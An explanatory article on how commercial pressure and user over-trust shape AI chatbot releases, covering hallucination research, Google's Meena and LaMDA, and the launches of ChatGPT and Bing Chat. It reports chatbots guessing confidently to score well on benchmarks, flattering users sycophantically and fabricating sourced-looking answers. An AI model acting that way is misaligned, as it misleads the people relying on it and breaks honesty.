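# Commercial pressure and user over-trust in decisions to release conversational AI

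## Release decisions and user trust: the background

Conversational AI is software that replies to people in written or spoken language, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each developer decides when a new system or version is ready for the public. Commercial pressure from rivals, investors, revenue goals and usage targets favours launching early. A reason for caution is the risk of over-trust, which occurs when users believe, follow or depend on a system more than its reliability or nature warrants.

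Suppose a driver in a small town gets a parking fine and asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal. It politely replies that she has 28 days from the date on the notice, that she must appeal in writing, and that photographs will help. Nothing in the reply indicates that the 28 days is a guess. She posts her appeal on day 20, but the town allows only 14 days, so the council rejects it and adds a late fee. Her over-trust in the chatbot became over-reliance when she acted on its answer.

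### Where plausible falsehoods come from

A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until its probabilities fit an enormous body of text. To produce a reply, the software picks a likely next word, appends it and repeats. This basic loop does not check whether the sentence is true, although many chatbots now add web search. In *LaMDA*, a paper on a dialogue model of that name, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues at Google (2022) gave an early warning of "plausible but incorrect statements". A confident falsehood of this kind is usually called a hallucination.

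In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The answers were a statistics term, an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none included an admission of ignorance. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attribute such answers partly to pretraining, which can lead to them even when the training text contains no errors.

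The argument goes through an easier task than writing. Sort the plausible statements on some matter into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. Draw a statement, half the time from the valid text and half the time at random from the errors, and use the model's own probabilities to classify it (above $1/|E|$ counts as valid). Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

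Here $\text{err}$ is the share of errors among the statements that the model generates, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid" task, and $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is small as well. If the model's probabilities separate true birthdays from false ones no better than a coin toss, the bound comes close to 1, and nearly every birthday the model generates will be wrong. A second result, for a simplified setting, is that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong, whereas the appeal deadline of one small town probably appears once or never.

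Later training could in principle teach a model to withhold such answers, but most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. If abstaining earned 75% credit, guessing would raise the expected score only when the answer was more than 75% likely to be right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher ordinary accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini answers almost everything and gets over three quarters of it wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

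Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations can be eliminated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that they are not inevitable, because a model can abstain from answering. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid them across all inputs. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, which presumably includes "I don't know". Either way, a team deciding whether to launch a system has to expect that some of its confident answers will be false.

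### Why conversation invites trust

The driver might have doubted the same wrong number if a search engine had shown it to her on a badly made web page. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) contrasts chatbots with factory automation. An operator usually knows what a machine is for and where its limits lie, and comes to trust it slowly, by watching it perform. With a chatbot, the conversational form builds much of that trust before the user has checked anything, because the replies arrive promptly, fit the question and sound like a knowledgeable person. The resulting trust is often "higher, faster, and less calibrated".

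Anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that are not human, may not fully explain this trust. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) concludes that anthropomorphism raises engagement and trust, including misplaced trust. But *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports more mixed results from an experiment with about 2,400 people in several countries. Participants who used the most humanlike version of a chatbot rated it as more humanlike than those who used the least humanlike version did theirs, though this effect varied by country. They did not rate it as significantly more intelligent or competent. A friendly manner may therefore make a chatbot seem more like a person without making its facts more believable. The driver may have trusted "28 days" simply because it was specific and well put.

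### Three forms of over-trust

The driver believed a false answer. Developers can test for false answers by checking responses against sources. Thoppilan and colleagues did this with a measure called groundedness, which is the percentage of responses with claims about the external world that are supported by authoritative sources. The measure excludes responses that make no such claims. Their example is "That's a great idea", which doesn't affect the score even if the idea is bad.

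One easily missed form of over-trust is accepting flattery as judgement. Suppose a driver asks whether she was wrong to block a neighbour's gate, and the chatbot assures her that anyone in her position would have done the same. She takes this for an outside opinion. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found it in all kinds of advice. Across 11 models, replies affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than human replies did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The Decoder, a technology news site, highlighted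 a question about leaving rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors should carry their rubbish home. The reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o called the user's intention "commendable" and described the lack of bins as regrettable.

Reddit's verdicts reflect one community's norms, though Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other human judges. Participants in their experiments described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" and "honest", which is more telling evidence of over-trust. When the researchers attributed a reply to an AI rather than a person, participants trusted it less and rated it lower, but it changed their view of their own conduct just as much.

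Emotional reliance is dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that may harm the user or displace other people. It can develop without false statements or flattery. Even if a chatbot gave the driver only accurate, sober replies, she could still end up talking to it every night instead of to her sister. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 1.4% of the user discussion concerned addiction. Some people described depending on ChatGPT's validation, while many others found the flattery merely irritating. The 1.4% is a share of what people chose to write about, so it doesn't measure how common addiction is among users in general.

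False answers, flattery and dependence can make each other worse. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) raises the possibility that users who read praise as a sign of accuracy will stop checking for errors. The three problems still need separate tests. A fact-checker can catch a false deadline in one reply, but detecting flattery requires comparing the reply with what a candid person would have said, and dependence can't be detected from a single reply. Even for false answers, counting errors doesn't measure how often people accept them, and researchers have separate formulas for that.

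### How a release proceeds

After it had to withdraw a ChatGPT update in spring 2025, OpenAI described its routine for updating the product in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This is one company's account at one date, but the steps are typical enough to serve as a general outline.

A release decision begins with a candidate model, which engineers make by training a pretrained model further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Teams often test small changes one at a time and then combine several into a single candidate, which may behave in ways that none of the changes produced alone.

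The next step is offline evaluation, which tests a model on fixed prompts without real users. OpenAI's evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Such scores can be misleading. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy for hallucination on four leading models, having each generate two answers and abstain if they disagreed. This reduced both wrong and correct answers, so a team that ranked candidates by accuracy alone would have rejected the version that made fewer errors.

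In red teaming, staff or outsiders deliberately try to provoke failures. OpenAI reserves it for its most advanced models and for products that open new risks, so a routine update may not get it. Some safety tests are blocking evaluations, meaning a failure stops the launch. In early 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches, though it promised to start treating such faults as grounds for blocking.

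Expert testing is less formal. Experienced staff talk with the candidate model at length and judge whether it behaves as it should. OpenAI informally calls this "vibe checks". After the safety checks, the company runs an A/B test in which a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one. It then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

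The developer usually makes the release decision itself, using evidence that it gathered or commissioned. OpenAI wrote "we decided to launch" about the failed update without naming a person or committee, so an outsider cannot tell who had the power to stop it. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require behavioural audits before deployment, which would mean that someone other than the developer produced at least some of the evidence.

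After launch, the company monitors what happens. Anthropic, for instance, ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. If monitoring reveals a serious enough problem, the last resort is a rollback to an earlier version. Rolling back OpenAI's update took about 24 hours, and a rollback does not help people who have already acted on what they read.

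### Why commercial pressure and over-trust go together

A company can release a flattering model without anyone intending it. Human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out, and a model trained on their ratings learns to give such answers. If the company then adds thumbs-up clicks to the training and uses a similar count of clicks to decide the A/B test, the same bias can affect both how the model is trained and which version is released.

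In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live-chat experiment, where 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own, the sycophantic version raised their stated willingness to return by 13%. It also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. The participants were Americans who answered a questionnaire after one session, and the experiments compared approval with disapproval, with no neutral reply. Still, a product manager who saw a 13% rise in users' stated willingness to return would normally consider the version a success.

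Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models on real conversations after rewriting the replies in a warmer tone, with the content meant to stay the same. The warm versions gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user voiced a mistaken belief, and to about 12 when the user sounded sad. (The paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of its four task averages, which run from 4.9 to 8.6.) Retraining three of the models in a cold style caused no comparable drop in accuracy, so warmth appears to be the cause. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except in the smallest model, so a team relying on those tests would have missed the problem in the other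 four.

This seems at odds with another result from Cheng and colleagues, who found that a warm style did not change how people judged their own conduct when only the tone of a reply varied. Perhaps a warm tone misleads few people by itself, and problems arise when training for warmth changes the claims in the model's replies.

Over-trust is not always profitable. Flattery annoys some customers, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Cheng and colleagues that developers lack incentives to curb sycophancy. Developers seem to have that incentive once the flattery is blatant enough for people to complain. In 2022, Google's LaMDA team aimed to make responses interesting, and usefully distinguished this goal from drawing the user into further conversation. A company that measures success by usage will find it hard to keep the two goals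 separate.

### The case for early release, and its limits

Delaying a chatbot's release also withholds help from people who could use it to draft a letter or understand a diagnosis, and a developer has to weigh that loss when deciding whether to launch. Developers also discover uses after release that no test writer thought of. OpenAI admitted that its evaluations "won't catch everything", and that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, put the number of users at 500 million a week, and no panel of testers resembles that population.

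But with 500 million weekly users, a fault that affects one in a thousand would reach 500,000 people in a week, many of them before anyone at the company had read a complaint. Learning from release also works best for faults that users notice. People report crashes, but many click thumbs-up when a chatbot flatters them, and the driver who missed her deadline may never tell the developer what the council wrote back. The chance to learn from users is therefore a much better reason to release to a small group, and deliberately look for over-trust, than to release to everyone with a feedback button. OpenAI proposed something similar, an extra "alpha" phase for users who volunteer. But volunteers are probably keener and more critical than the average user, and a short trial with them would provide little evidence about someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for months.

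## Google's Meena and LaMDA, 2020 to 2022

Nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google had a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. Google kept the system, first called Meena and later LaMDA, from the public until August 2022, and then offered only a few narrow demos. It also published detailed tests of LaMDA during this time, so readers can compare its reasons for waiting with the scores.

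### The refusals

Meena grew out of a side project that Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started around 2018. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) described how Google scored it in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. Paid online workers held about 100 conversations with each of several chatbots and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what came before. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit many other remarks. Meena averaged 79% across the two questions, compared with 86% for a person, and scored much higher than the other chatbots.

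Crowdworkers judged whether each of Meena's replies made sense and whether it was specific. Neither question dealt with safety, and a false statement lost marks only if it seemed wrong to the crowdworker. Adiwardana and Luong left factuality for later work. They said they were not offering an outside demo because safety and bias were difficult problems, but they published no score for either. They also wrote that Google might share the trained model in the coming months to help researchers.

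Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story from early 2023, gives the fullest account of the team's attempts to release Meena. Its developers asked to release it, if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with its text generator GPT-2. Google's leadership refused. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the model design behind ChatGPT, then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Shazeer and De Freitas pressed Google to give outside researchers access, to build the chatbot into Google Assistant and later to release a public demo. Executives turned them down several times.

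From 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer looked for ways to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people a month were using for chores such as checking the weather. The work went no further than experiments in which the Assistant team used LaMDA to answer users' questions, and executives did not offer a public demo. At the company's annual conference in May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Google named Assistant, Search and Workspace as products in which LaMDA might improve conversation, according to 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020*.

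By then De Freitas and Shazeer were losing patience. Pichai personally asked them to stay but did not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found the company behind Character.AI. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, is the only source for another refusal. He said the company had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company. Google did announce AI Test Kitchen, an app with LaMDA demos, at that conference. Lemoine may have meant a wider release than the app, or an earlier opening date for it.

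### Safety, reputation and advertising

Google's stated reason for refusing was that the chatbot fell short of its standards for safety and fairness. Those standards came from seven AI principles that Pichai announced in 2018, around the time that employees were protesting against a military contract. One was that AI tools should be "built and tested for safety". Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said that leadership rejected the limited release of Meena on those grounds. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and was barred from wider releases for various reasons. The executives who made the decisions have not been named.

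The other explanation is that Google was protecting its reputation and its search advertising business, which brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2022. Current and former employees, also unnamed, told the Journal that years of controversy had made executives wary of the risk that public demos posed to both. In one of those controversies, Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, said Google fired her in late 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA and complained to colleagues about it. Google denied firing her and said the research wasn't rigorous enough.

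Nemade also supports part of this explanation. In *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, the journalist Kantrowitz quotes him as saying that public relations were "always top of mind for leaders". Nemade also pointed to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and had to withdraw after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. His two statements are compatible, since a chatbot that praises Hitler both fails a safety standard and embarrasses its maker. But he stopped working on Google's chatbot in 2020, so he has first-hand knowledge only of the early refusals.

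The worry about advertising could mean either that a chatbot scandal might drive people away from Google or that the chatbot might work so well that people stopped searching. In a New York Times story written after ChatGPT appeared, Grant and Metz suggested that Google "may be reluctant" to replace search with a technology ill suited to carrying digital ads, which had supplied over 80% of Google's revenue the year before. Fortune later made a similar point about chat-style answers taking business from search. Both passages are journalists' readings of Google's business, so they are weaker evidence than testimony from someone who attended the meetings. Under either reading, much of the commercial interest at stake favoured waiting, whereas a start-up with no search business to protect did not have this reason to hold back.

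Concern for users explains some of the refusals better than others. Putting LaMDA into Assistant could have exposed hundreds of millions of people to it at once, which is enough to explain the caution. Giving a few outside researchers access would have put hardly any ordinary users at risk, though an offensive screenshot could still have reached the newspapers. Nemade is convinced that Google would have held the technology back without pressure from OpenAI. When Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, it said that there was now a lot of excitement and that it wanted testers to have the product even if it wasn't perfect. Public excitement wouldn't change a fixed safety standard. Safety was probably one reason for the refusals, but it is unlikely to have been the only one.

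### How Google tested LaMDA for safety

Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA far more thoroughly than Google had tested Meena, at least in public. LaMDA's largest version had 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about 50 times as many as Meena. The researchers began by writing rules for LaMDA's responses, with three objectives: avoiding harm (which ruled out medical and financial advice as well as violent content), unjust treatment of groups, and harmful misinformation.

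Google employees and crowdworkers then held 8,000 dialogues with LaMDA, amounting to 48,000 turns. Some chatted naturally, others raised sensitive topics, and others tried to provoke a violation. Three raters judged each response, which passed if, for each objective, at least two of them cleared it. A response could therefore pass even if all three raters objected to it, as long as their objections concerned different objectives. For example, one rater might find it harmful, another biased and the third misleading.

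Of the 48,348 responses they labelled in this way, 6,538 were unsafe, or about 13.5%. Harm was by far the most common fault. The researchers used the labels to train LaMDA to predict how raters would judge a response, so that it could screen its own output. It first generates several candidate responses. It then estimates how safe each one is and discards any that fall below a threshold. Finally, it ranks the rest by

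$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

where each $P$ is the model's estimate of the probability that raters would apply that label. The user sees the response with the highest total.

Suppose LaMDA has two candidate replies to the driver who asked how long she had to appeal against her parking fine. The first is "It depends on your council, so check the notice", with probabilities of 0.9 for sensible, 0.5 for specific and 0.1 for interesting. It scores $3 \times 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.3$. The second is "You have 28 days from the date on the notice", with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and it scores 3.8. The second reply is a guess, but it scores higher, mainly because it is more specific. The formula has no term for truth, which LaMDA handled in a separate step.

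For the final safety test, the researchers held back 1,458 turns from the adversarial conversations. The largest model passed on 88.0% of them with pretraining alone, and the finished LaMDA passed on 95.2%, which left about 70 provocations that drew an unsafe response. The failure rate in ordinary use would presumably be lower, because most users don't set out to provoke a chatbot. But Tay's users did, and a few dozen bad replies would have been enough to cause a scandal.

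Extra training on human-labelled data improved LaMDA's safety score more than increasing the model's size did. Without that training, going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised the score only from 84.8% to 88.0%, whereas the 2-billion-parameter model with the training reached 93.8%. The amount of labelled data was small compared with the text used in pretraining. The researchers acknowledged that most of their testers found common faults and missed rare ones. All the testers were in the United States, and none of those who reported their age was 65 or older.

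Thoppilan and colleagues set no score that LaMDA had to reach before release. They called their work a recipe that might eventually lead to versions fit for production, and suggested that different products could use different safety thresholds. In the terms used for later launches, LaMDA's scores were recorded results rather than blocking evaluations, so an executive could have cited the 95.2% to argue for or against release.

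### How often LaMDA had a source

To reduce false statements, the researchers trained LaMDA to draft a reply, send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and then revise the draft using the results. When a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Miró. This is implausible because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for the two names together and found nothing to support the link. Its final reply left out Miró and instead mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, with a link to a gallery's website.

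The researchers measured the result on 784 turns from an existing set of conversations about many topics. Three raters checked each reply against known sources and decided by majority. The scores for the largest model, in per cent, show what each stage of training added:

| Version | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
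| With quality and safety training | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 |
| Full LaMDA, with look-up | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

At 73.2% groundedness, about 27 of every 100 LaMDA responses with factual claims lacked support from a known source, so a user who tried to check them would not have found confirmation. Those responses were not necessarily false, since a rater may find no source for a true claim about an obscure village, and a source can itself be wrong.

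Thoppilan and colleagues found known sources to support 73.2% of the replies that contained factual claims. These supported replies made up 62.3% of all replies. Dividing 62.3 by 73.2 gives 0.85, so about 85 replies in 100 contained a factual claim. Roughly 23 in 100 contained one without a known source, a little lower than the 27 in 100 among replies with factual claims.

LaMDA's citation accuracy was 65%, meaning it supplied a web address in about two thirds of the replies that needed one. Well-known facts, such as the number of legs on a horse, did not need one. A link lets a careful user check the answer, but it can also make a bad answer look researched. When one tester asked how many apples he would have left if he gave away 18,371 of his 184,624, LaMDA answered "6" instead of 166,253 and attached a link to a homework-help site.

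Some of LaMDA's errors were easy to miss. One tester asked repeatedly about the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin's landing on the moon. LaMDA correctly replied twice that he had never landed there, and gave a source the first time. The tester then asked what Gagarin had collected in space, and LaMDA answered that he brought back samples of moon rock. A user who had just seen LaMDA correct a false belief would have had good reason to trust its next answer.

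LaMDA also scored higher on interestingness than the crowdworkers who wrote comparison replies, but far lower on groundedness when the crowdworkers could use search tools. The researchers cautioned that these crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to be witty, so the result is weak evidence of how LaMDA compares with people at their best. Still, users are likely to over-trust a system that is more interesting than a hired person but less well sourced.

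### What the safety score left out

Some of LaMDA's safety rules discouraged over-reliance. When a user asked whether to buy shares in Ford, LaMDA suggested a financial adviser and kept declining to give advice, even after the user insisted that it could. A rater can spot a violation of such a rule in a single reply.

Emotional reliance takes time to develop. Thoppilan and colleagues stated that their approach to safety "does not capture delayed undesirable impacts", such as a dependency relation. This was already an old concern, and they cited Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Their safety dialogues lasted five to ten turns each, which is too short for dependence to develop. They also left to future work whether LaMDA might manipulate users or exploit their trust.

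They also warned about anthropomorphism. People tend to apply social expectations to a system that behaves like a person, "even when explicitly aware" that it isn't one, and may share personal information when it appears to do the same. If that is right, telling users they are talking to software will not be enough to prevent attachment.

LaMDA's scoring did not discourage the model from making such claims about itself. The raters who checked for groundedness ignored these claims because the model often improvised a character, and they could not verify what the character said. "I baked three cakes last week" therefore did not affect its groundedness score. The exemption makes sense in a test of general knowledge, but it meant that LaMDA could claim a childhood, a father or feelings without lowering that score.

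In one printed example, asked what to do about feeling depressed, the model with pretraining alone suggested a shower, a walk or a book, then calling a friend, and finally seeing a psychiatrist. LaMDA, after safety training, replied that it watches stand-up comedy, which makes you laugh and forget about it. LaMDA's reply is friendlier and seems to come from a person with their own habits, but it doesn't suggest calling a friend or seeing a psychiatrist. The researchers acknowledged that some of LaMDA's replies in this set were still problematic. They picked the examples by hand, so this one doesn't show how common the pattern was.

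### Blake Lemoine

In June 2022 Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA was sentient, and he published conversations with it. Google dismissed him in July, according to TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*. The company said his concerns lacked merit and his disclosures broke its employment and data-security policies. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* noted that most experts rejected his claim that LaMDA was sentient.

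The experts consider Lemoine's belief a case of over-trust. He was an engineer at the company that built LaMDA, and he knew he was talking to a program. The usual remedies for misplaced belief are to label the chatbot as software and teach users how it works, but he already had more of this information than any customer would. He also cared enough about his conclusion to lose his job over it, which suggests an attachment rather than a passing opinion. His case fits the warning about anthropomorphism that his colleagues had published a few months earlier.

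Lemoine was one person, however, and Google had been testing LaMDA internally for about a year by the autumn of 2022. His case shows that technical knowledge doesn't always protect people from believing that a model has feelings, but not how many users would react as he did. The LaMDA team had measured how well sourced the model's claims were, but not how often people came to this belief, so it lacked the data to settle how worried to be.

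If Lemoine's account of the May 2022 conference is true, his attachment to LaMDA helped stop a launch. It is unclear whether executives were then concerned about harm to users or bad publicity.

### AI Test Kitchen

Google opened LaMDA to some outsiders in August 2022 through AI Test Kitchen, the phone app it had announced in May. People registered their interest, and Google let them in by stages, one country after another. The app reached New Zealand in October, on Android and iPhones.

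The app had three demos. In "Imagine It", the user named a place and LaMDA offered ways to imagine exploring it. "List It" broke a goal or topic down into smaller tasks. "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" came closest to open conversation, but it was limited to dogs, partly to test whether LaMDA stayed on the subject when users tried to change it. A chatbot limited to dogs can still give false answers, but users are much less likely to ask it about a legal deadline or a failing marriage.

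Before the launch, product experts attacked the model in a red-teaming exercise and found harmful outputs that earlier tests had missed. LaMDA sometimes produced stereotypes based on gender or culture. It also had trouble telling harmless uses of certain terms from hostile ones, and sometimes failed to respond. Google added filters that removed words or phrases that broke its policies on sexual, hateful, violent or illegal content and on personal information. It also added techniques for keeping conversations on topic. In its announcement for New Zealand, Google told users that this work had "minimised the risk, but not eliminated it".

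Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and Google planned to use the ratings to improve its products. The narrow topics probably protected users more than the ratings did, since a user who believes a false statement won't rate it untrue.

Google justified the app by saying that outside feedback was the most helpful next step for improving LaMDA. Much the same argument would have supported the limited release that Meena's developers wanted in 2020. By the time Google accepted it, De Freitas and Shazeer had been gone for most of a year. The delay had also given Google time to let the model look up information, train it for safety and red-team it, and the 2020 version had no published safety results. If a few dozen researchers had been given access in 2020, they might have found the same faults sooner, with little risk to anyone else.

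### The argument of December 2022

ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, with none of Test Kitchen's limits on topic. Within about two weeks, Google employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered the question, which was the highest-rated one according to Windows Central's *Google won't make a competitor to Microsoft Azure-powered ChatGPT*. That article, like the other published accounts of the meeting, relied on a report by CNBC.

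Dean agreed that chatbots met a real need, but said they "can make stuff up". 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) reported his example that a model, when uncertain, may output that elephants lay the largest eggs. Dean described factual accuracy as really important for anything resembling search, and bias and safety as paramount in other uses. Google therefore had to move more conservatively than a small start-up, because of its size and the "reputational risk". Until then it had mostly used its language models "under the covers", for instance to recognise searches that suggested someone needed personal help and direct them to an organisation that offered it.

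Named executives had now said on the record that concern for Google's reputation was a reason for holding back its chatbots. Earlier evidence of this motive had come from former and anonymous staff. The executives also linked the concern to users' trust. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* explained their argument that a chatbot's mistakes could damage people's confidence in the company's more trusted products. Someone who caught LaMDA in a falsehood might start to doubt Google Search.

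The same trust could also harm users directly, by leading them to believe a false answer because it came from Google. Someone who has relied on Google for years to find opening hours and drug doses may also trust a chatbot with the same name, even if it is unreliable. Pichai later gave Bloomberg the example of a parent looking up a child's dose of Tylenol, a painkiller. Fortune quoted him as saying "there's no room to get that wrong". On this reasoning, a trusted company should hold its chatbot to a higher standard than an unknown company should, and LaMDA's 73.2% was a poor score for a company whose main product was finding reliable information.

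The employees who asked the question also had a point, because people who wanted a chatbot in December 2022 could use ChatGPT, so Google's restraint protected them only from Google's own false answers. Pichai and Dean had not named a score that the models had to reach or a date when the restraint would end. Dean said Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", and Pichai told staff that the company had to be "bold and responsible" and that 2023 would be a "point of inflection" for AI in conversation and search.

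## ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard: the launches of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT with hardly any publicity two weeks before it prompted the question at Google's December meeting. By the end of March 2023, Microsoft had opened Bing Chat to the public and Google had opened Bard. All three companies labelled their chatbots as unfinished, and each had evidence before launch that its chatbot gave false or disturbing answers.

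### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022, calling the release a "research preview". The model was a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training for dialogue, and software developers already had access to models from the same family. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. One of them, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, said that ChatGPT scored about the same as its predecessors on standard benchmarks but was easier to access and use.

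Because the technology was familiar, the team kept the release standard it had used for earlier models. Staff and outside groups tried to break the chatbot, and trusted users used early versions for a few months. Schulman said the biggest worry was factuality, "because the model likes to fabricate things". The team decided that ChatGPT could be released if it was more factual and safer than the models already available, such as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. "Limited evaluations" suggested that it was a bit better on both counts. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that testers had found unwanted outputs, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced, so the risk "felt fine" for a research preview.

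A comparison like this measures the risk per answer, but not how many people will get answers or how readily they will believe them. Most of InstructGPT's users were developers, and the driver with the parking fine would probably never have come across it. If a new model makes a fifth fewer errors per answer but has ten times as many users, each asking as much as before, people will receive eight times as many false answers. The dialogue format that made ChatGPT pleasant to use also encourages users to trust its answers.

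OpenAI did not foresee how many people would use ChatGPT. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2023), staff bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, hadn't noticed the launch.

In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) openly listed the model's limitations, starting with "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It explained that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly, and that the people who ranked answers during training preferred long ones that looked comprehensive. OpenAI asked users for feedback on harmful outputs in ordinary use and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits.

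OpenAI's board had formal authority over the company but no chance to object to ChatGPT's launch. Helen Toner, a former director, testified in 2026 that the board learned of it from social media, the Daily Journal reported. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board "voiced extreme concern" that it had not been told about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Both were testifying in a lawsuit Elon Musk brought against OpenAI, which he lost, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Neither is a neutral witness. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Toner had voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. But their accounts agree, even though they come from different sides of OpenAI's quarrels.

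Commercial pressure affected ChatGPT's release date, even though the product was free. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that staff had only two weeks to prepare the launch. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that the hurry followed rumours inside OpenAI that Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, was building a chatbot. This is compatible with the months of beta testing that Schulman described, since OpenAI could have tested the model for months and then rushed its release.

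### Bing Chat

Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, and in late 2022 it was building a version of OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. ChatGPT's release upset some Microsoft executives, who had "misgivings about the timing", according to an article republished by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team. Microsoft unveiled the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and admitted people from a waiting list. It told investors that each percentage point of the search-advertising market was worth about $2 billion in revenue. Google held most of that market, so Microsoft had a lot to gain and was risking much less search business than Google would.

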